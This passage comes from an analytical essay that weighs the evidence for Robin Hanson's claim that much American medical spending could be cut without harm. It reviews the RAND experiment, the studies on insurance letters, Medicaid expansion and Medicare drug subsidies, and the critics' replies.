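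Hanson likewise sets aside insurance trials in Nicaragua, Cambodia and Mexico because insurance did not change how much care people used. He also concedes that the main experiments found no clear effects partly because they were too small. His best reply is that the RAND experiment's result surprised its funders, many of whom had expected free medicine to make people much healthier.

### Tax letters and deaths

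Detecting an effect on deaths takes a far larger experiment, and a budget shortfall at the US tax authority happened to create one. In 2017 the agency planned to write to 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance, but its budget covered only 3.9 million letters, and it chose the recipients at random. The letters raised the share with insurance by little more than one percentage point. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin used tax records to compare deaths over the next two years. Among people aged 45 to 64 who had previously lacked insurance, they found one fewer death for every 1,648 people sent a letter, with a p-value of 0.01. They found no effect on deaths among younger adults or children.

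Hanson first called the result marginal. He then checked the paper's appendix, where the three economists had tried five other age ranges and got p-values of 0.044, 0.052, 0.069, 0.252 and 0.319. He also thought the effect was far too large. The paper's main estimate was that each month of insurance cut deaths by about 10 per cent. Compounded over 24 months, this would make uninsured people about 13 times as likely to die as insured people.

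In an email that Alexander printed in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Goldin answered that adding younger adults to the sample should weaken the result, because they rarely die and the letters persuaded fewer of them to buy insurance. The first months of insurance may also prevent more deaths than later ones, which would make Hanson's compounding invalid. Goldin considers the paper strong evidence that insurance reduces deaths but weak evidence about how much, and thinks the low end of its range is most likely.

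To check whether chance could explain the result, the economists randomly sorted people into fake treatment and control groups 1,000 times, and almost none of the fake differences was as large as the real one. This test uses the same age range the economists chose, so it doesn't address Hanson's complaint about that choice. Two other findings are more persuasive. The groups had similar death rates before the letters went out and diverged afterwards, and the letters made no difference to deaths among people who had already bought insurance.

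The size of the estimate is less of a problem for the paper than Hanson suggests. A study with low power reaches significance only when its estimate is unusually large, so when it detects a real effect, the estimate is usually too high. The letters probably saved some lives among uninsured people in late middle age, though fewer than the main estimate implies. We can learn little from the study about people who already have good insurance, since the letters barely changed their coverage.

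### Thirty-seven million low-income adults

Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer's *Saved by Medicaid* (2025) linked census and tax records for 37 million low-income adults, a far larger sample than the Oregon study's, and compared states that expanded Medicaid at different times with states that did not. Death rates among low-income adults fell by 2.5 per cent in the states that expanded. Because enrolment rose by only about 12 percentage points, this implies that mortality among new enrollees fell by about 21 per cent (2.5 ÷ 0.12). The government spent about $179,000 for each year of life saved.

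States chose whether to expand insurance, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. The result assumes that death rates in the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar paths. Earlier comparisons had also found that expanding insurance saved lives, but Hanson distrusted them because researchers can try many analyses and publish the most striking. That objection applies much less here because Wyse and Meyer registered their plan of analysis in advance.

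This is the best evidence that covering the uninsured poor saves lives. It does not conflict with the Oregon experiment, whose sample was too small to detect even the expected effect of diabetes drugs. Some of the benefit may come from protection against debt, but a fall in deaths this large is probably due at least partly to medical care.

Wyse and Meyer's result doesn't show that more care would benefit someone who already has good insurance. RAND is still the best experiment on that question, and it found a benefit close to zero for the average person. The most serious evidence on the other side comes from *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing*, which Goldin recommended to Alexander. It compared 65-year-olds on Medicare whose drug budgets varied with their month of birth. Patients who spent more than their budget suddenly had to pay more for their drugs. Deaths rose by 13.9 per cent for each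 $100 a month less in the budget.

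## Could medical spending be cut in half without harm?

In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, Hanson proposed halving American medical spending, claiming that the US could do this "without substantial net health costs". RAND was still the only large randomised experiment he could cite. He expected some patients to lose care they need and others to escape care that would have hurt them, with little change in average health.

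### From RAND to one half

Hanson starts with changes in medical spending that researchers have already observed, such as those caused by differences in prices or in doctors' local habits. These changes make little visible difference to health, so he infers that they add or remove helpful and harmful care in roughly equal amounts. A new cut of the same kind should do the same. He bases a cut of 30 per cent on the RAND experiment, and extends it to 50 per cent because the US spends so much more than other nations without obviously better health.

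Medicine took about one sixth of national income at the time. Half of that is one twelfth, or 8.3 per cent, which Hanson describes as equivalent to an 8 per cent pay raise. Medicine's share is now somewhat larger. Health care was 17.5 per cent of GDP in 2014, according to federal accounts, and Hanson has since used 19.7 per cent for 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

The weakest step in Hanson's argument is going from a 30 per cent cut to a 50 per cent cut. If families with free care in the RAND experiment spent 100 units, those who paid 95 per cent of their bills spent about 70, and Hanson wants to reach 50. The last 20 units, two fifths of the whole cut, would come out of care that people bought even when they paid almost the full price. The experiment did not test what happens when people lose that care. Most insured Americans also pay part of their bills already, so some of the first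 30 units of savings have already happened.

The comparison with other nations doesn't show that patients could safely go without half their care, because a country can spend more without getting more care. David Cutler, a Harvard economist who replied to the essay, noted that administration takes 14 per cent of insurance premiums in the US and less than 5 per cent in countries with a single public insurer. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Britain spends about half as much per person and gets roughly equal health. He compares the difference to American colleges, which charge more than they used to but don't teach any better. If high prices and paperwork explain much of the difference in medical spending, the US could save a great deal by paying less for the same care.

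### How Hanson would cut

Hanson would begin by cutting government and corporate subsidies for medicine, including direct payments, tax exemptions and regulatory requirements. He would also like people to give medicine less prestige. After that, the government could tax medicine, limit it by law, or nationalise the industry and hold down its budget. He thinks almost any of these methods would bring large gains, though he admits none is politically realistic. He would leave research budgets alone, and he is happy to favour immunisation, infant care and emergency care over other medicine.

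The evidence supports some of these methods better than others. Ending a subsidy makes patients pay more, as the RAND experiment did. A budget limit leaves the choice to officials and doctors, who may drop very different treatments than patients would, so RAND is a poor guide to its effects.

Hanson also argues that the savings could buy more health elsewhere. He cites a study that followed 3,600 adults for seven and a half years and linked low physical activity to dying about fifteen years earlier. But illness keeps people from exercising, so the study has the same weakness as the comparisons between regions.

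Hanson asks experts who doubt the old evidence to support a new RAND experiment, ideally with more patients and a longer follow-up. He estimates that treating ten thousand people would cost one forty-thousandth of a year's medical spending. That is a small price for a better answer, but ten thousand is less than twice the 5,800 people in RAND's insurance plans, so the margins of error would shrink by only about a quarter. The experiment would probably still be too small to measure an effect on deaths unless it ran much longer.

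### Three economists reply

Cato Unbound printed replies from three health economists, who all agreed that the US wastes a lot of money on medicine. One of them, Cutler, accepted Hanson's figure of half. He estimated that cutting spending in high-spending regions to the level of low-spending ones would save 25 to 30 per cent of Medicare's budget, and that simpler administration would save another 10 per cent of medical spending. Fewer errors and better information could bring the total close to half.

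Cutler objects that new medical technology has been worth its price. When President Eisenhower had a heart attack in 1955, his doctors gave him bed rest and morphine. By 2007, a patient would get clot-busting drugs and perhaps bypass surgery. Care for the first few months cost about $25,000, and deaths after heart attacks had fallen by three quarters. Cutler asks people whether they would prefer today's care, or 1975's care and an extra $5,000 a year, and hardly anyone chooses 1975's care.

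That question is weak evidence against Hanson because he thinks people overrate medicine. It also offers the wrong alternative, since a country that halved its spending could still use cheap drugs invented after 1975. The fall in deaths is better evidence, but it concerns the value of new treatments as a whole. As Cutler says, a country can buy valuable technology and then use too much of it. He wants to reduce the waste by monitoring what doctors do and paying them more for better care. He distrusts higher prices for patients because they "appear to cut back indiscriminately".

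Dana Goldman, who then directed health economics at RAND, agrees in Cato Unbound's *Half Right* (2007) that better nutrition, sanitation and habits explain much of the gain in lifespan. But he warns that the RAND experiment took place before many of the best modern drugs were available, including those for HIV, high cholesterol and heart failure. Better treatment accounted for about half the fall in American deaths from coronary heart disease between 1980 and 2000. Goldman thinks that the country should spend much less on some kinds of care and much more on others, and that total spending might even need to rise.

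Alan Garber, a physician and economist at Stanford, wrote that Hanson's diagnosis "is not particularly controversial. His solution is." Garber's example is the antibiotic ampicillin, which saves lives in meningitis, does little for most children's ear infections and does nothing for a cold except cause side effects. A general cut would reduce all three uses. He would first pay for research into which treatments are worth their price, then change insurance so that patients and doctors have reason to choose them.

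### The monkey trap

Hanson compared his critics to a monkey that reaches into a gourd for a nut and gets caught because it won't let go of the nut to free its hand. The nut is the effective medicine somewhere in the second half of spending, and the gourd is the useless and harmful care around it. He was glad to look for better ways to tell effective care from the rest, but saw no reason to keep paying for everything in the meantime. He added that cutting only a quarter of medical spending would be worth a 4 per cent raise.

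A cut of about 30 per cent is much easier to defend than a cut of half, because the RAND experiment found a reduction of about that size. Goldman conceded that spending could fall by that much "with minimal loss of health for those with generous coverage", at least with the medicine of the late 1970s.

Hanson then asked the three economists why studies of total spending would mislead. Goldman pointed to ACE inhibitors, blood-pressure drugs that help people with diabetes and that some patients stop taking when the price rises. Hanson answered that a few treatments picked because they help can't show that extra medicine helps on balance. His logic is sound, but if price rises stop people taking good drugs, health stays the same only if the price rises also prevent an equal amount of harm, and Hanson does not identify where that harm is.

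Goldman's better argument was about hospital care. Any sensible insurance plan limits how much a patient pays in a year, and a heart attack puts the patient over that limit at once. Higher prices therefore can't affect whether the surgeon operates, but they can affect whether patients take the pills that might prevent a heart attack. Raising prices to cut spending would mostly reduce cheap, routine care and leave much of the expensive care untouched.

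Hanson accused his critics of a double standard. If decades of studies had shown that child car seats save lives, he wrote, experts would call for subsidies without waiting to learn which children benefit most. They disagreed less about policy than this suggests. Garber thought that limiting the tax break for health insurance would reduce overuse. Goldman proposed insurance that covered only large bills, with free treatments where these were proven to work and to save money, such as blood-pressure drugs. The government would subsidise this insurance for the uninsured poor with the money raised by ending the tax break on more generous insurance. Hanson said he would prefer Goldman's plan to the existing system.

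### Which care do patients drop?

Everyone in the debate agreed that patients buy less care when they pay more for it. Whether a cut is safe depends largely on which care they give up. RAND's doctors compared the extra care that people got when it was free with the care that everyone got. They found no significant difference in how appropriate the care was or how severe the patients' conditions were.

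Hanson concludes from this that if common care is much more valuable than extra care, patients must be better than doctors at telling them apart, since patients chose what to skip. If they aren't, he argues, common care may be little better than extra care. But a rating of "appropriate" doesn't measure how large the benefit is. Cleaning a small cut and treating meningitis are both appropriate, and patients without medical training can tell which matters less. RAND's ratings therefore can't show whether patients gave up the least valuable care.

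Newer evidence on drugs is worse for Hanson. *The Health Costs of Cost Sharing* (Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer, 2024) linked smaller Medicare drug budgets to more deaths. Monthly budgets varied with birth month because new members got the same allowance for the rest of the calendar year, whenever they joined. With a hypothetical allowance of $2,400, someone who joined in March would have $240 a month, while someone who joined in September would have $600. For each $100 less a month, about a quarter of the average budget, deaths were 13.9 per cent higher, or roughly 134 a month for every 100,000 people rather than 118.

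Chandra and colleagues also found that the patients most at risk of heart attacks cut back more than others on the drugs that would help them most, such as cholesterol-lowering statins. In a survey of 65-year-olds, only a third thought that going without their drugs for up to a month could have serious consequences. Providing the missing drugs would have cost about $11,300 for each extra year of life, far less than the $179,000 that Wyse and Meyer estimated for expanding Medicaid.

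The size of the effect on deaths is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers looked for the same pattern in 544 comparisons where this budget rule did not apply, and found an effect at least as large in about 12 of them. Stopping a drug suddenly can also do more harm than never starting it, so a price that patients could plan for might kill fewer of them. But the finding about statins directly shows which care patients drop, and it contradicts the idea that they know best what they can do without.

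A much larger study in the New England Journal of Medicine, *Loss of Subsidized Drug Coverage and Mortality among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Poor Americans who have both Medicare and Medicaid automatically get subsidized prescriptions. People who lost Medicaid between January and June kept the subsidy until December, while people who lost Medicaid between July and December kept it until the following December. Someone who lost Medicaid in July rather than June could therefore keep the subsidy eleven months longer.

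The study followed almost 1.9 million people. After 17 months, 78.3 of every 1,000 who left Medicaid early in the year had died, compared with 75.3 of those who left late. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference of 3 deaths per 1,000, which had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.1 to 3.9. Among the fifth who had spent most on drugs, the difference was 5.6 per 1,000. People who leave Medicaid in spring may differ from those who leave in autumn, but if the drugs were keeping people alive, one would expect the larger difference seen among heavy users of medicine.

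The overall difference came from an average of less than two months of lost subsidy. In *Loss of subsidized drug coverage and mortality following Medicaid disenrollment* (Roberts, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025), four of the researchers multiply it by six to estimate that a full year without the subsidy would cause 18 extra deaths per 1,000. This assumes that every month without the subsidy is as harmful as the months they observed. For people with only partial Medicaid, whose incomes are slightly higher, they estimate 13.2 extra deaths per 1,000. They add that scaling up Chandra's result gives 12. However, that close match depends on applying an estimate for $100 a month to a subsidy worth $600 a year.

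Both studies concern people on Medicare, whom the RAND experiment left out. They show that making older people pay more for drugs is a dangerous way to cut spending, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that almost any method would do. They don't show that all marginal medicine is valuable, since scans and surgery may be quite different from heart drugs.

Hanson proposes a system that doesn't rely on patients' judgement. The government would pay a private health plan according to how well each member was that year, perhaps $100,000 for someone healthy and $50,000 for someone disabled. The plan would pay all the member's medical bills, and companies would bid for the right to cover each person. If a $5,000 treatment raises the chance of a healthy year instead of a disabled one by 20 percentage points, the plan expects to gain 0.2 × $50,000 = $10,000, so it pays for the treatment.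 A $400 scan that raises the chance by half a point is worth only $250 to the plan, so the plan skips it. The plan would have good reason to provide statins. The system would depend on inspectors measuring people's health fairly, and companies with this much money at stake would try hard to influence them.

### What counts as marginal?

In 2024 Alexander made a different argument against the theory on Astral Codex Ten. He looked at survival among people who were already ill, because better sanitation and greater wealth should matter less at that point. The share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20 per cent in 1995 to 12.4 per cent in 2015, although the 2015 patients were on average 2.7 years older. Five-year survival with congestive heart failure rose from 29 to 60 per cent after 1970, and survival from childhood cancers also improved.

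Hanson replied that people may now be healthier when they fall ill, and that screening finds mild cancers which would never have killed anyone. Earlier diagnosis can inflate cancer survival, because survival is measured from the date of diagnosis. It is a much less convincing explanation for improved survival after heart attacks. Better treatment probably accounts for a good part of that improvement.

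Hanson's stronger reply was that these treatments matter to his claim only if many people get them and many others don't. If every hospital gives heart-attack patients aspirin, aspirin can save thousands of lives without making marginal medicine any more useful. Survival rates therefore refute the view that medicine doesn't work, which Hanson says he never held. They are also a reason to worry about cutting spending in half, because a cut that large would have to include care that nearly everyone gets, as well as marginal medicine.

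Alexander then asked how anyone could carry out such a cut, since a patient who would have had ten treatments this year would need to know which five to give up. He offered Hanson three positions. If nobody can tell good care from bad but the average treatment is worth having, people should keep all their care. If nobody can tell and the average treatment isn't worth its price, Hanson should distrust antibiotics and cancer care as much as any other treatment. If people can tell, they should drop the bad care and keep the good, which is what most doctors already believe.

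In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson chose the last position. He added that the usual medical view doesn't identify enough marginal medicine to cut spending in half, and that he doesn't claim the rest works "well". He suggested five ways for a patient to recognise marginal care:

- Check how the treatment is rated by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews clinical trials.
- Ask whether doctors use it in regions that spend little on medicine.
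- Ask whether small hospitals offer it.
- Ask your doctor how strongly they recommend it, and decline if the answer is lukewarm.
- Ask whether you would pay for it yourself if insurance did not.

This advice is more practical than anything in the 2007 essay, but parts of it fit badly with the evidence. Hanson had used the RAND experiment to argue that doctors can't distinguish common care from extra care, yet he now recommends asking them. The high-risk patients in Chandra's study in effect had to judge whether their statins were worth the money, and many judged wrongly. The Cochrane ratings are the best of the five, although they rely on trials of single treatments, which Hanson otherwise distrusts.

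Alexander also gave the example of a $300 helmet that specialists had recommended to correct the shape of his baby son's head. The studies of such helmets were neither very good nor very bad, but if a normal head shape was worth $30,000 to him, a 1 per cent chance that the helmet would work was enough to justify the price. The RAND experiment doesn't help with a decision like this. But the same reasoning would justify almost any cheap treatment with a large possible benefit, which is one way a country ends up with too much medicine.

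Alexander concluded in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care* that Hanson's clarified position was "not too far away from mine". He already believed that doctors order too many tests, prescribe antibiotics for viruses and perform some operations that work only as placebos, though he wasn't sure this added up to half. He still disagreed with Hanson about the insurance experiments and about how carefully the cuts would have to be chosen. He thought even small mistakes in halving medicine could kill more people than the Iraq War. He also warned that some apparent waste has value the experiments never measured. For example, the benefit of a drug that spares someone a day of agony from an ear infection doesn't show up in a health survey a year later.

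### Has Hanson changed his mind?

Hanson does not seem to have changed his view since. He began a February 2025 post on Overcoming Bias by mentioning his recent tweets on "the ineffectiveness of Medicine" and the waste that people could cut, according to Bored Reading, a site that collects blog posts. In *Three Kinds of Contrarian*, an Overcoming Bias post written after the exchange with Alexander, he says that most experts in related fields think medicine has a high health value, and that the best theory and evidence contradict this.

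Hanson's wording still varies. He told Alexander that marginal medicine typically has a small but nonzero effect. He told Watson-Howland, in an interview in *More Medicine Doesn't Make You Healthier*, that "the average effect is zero".
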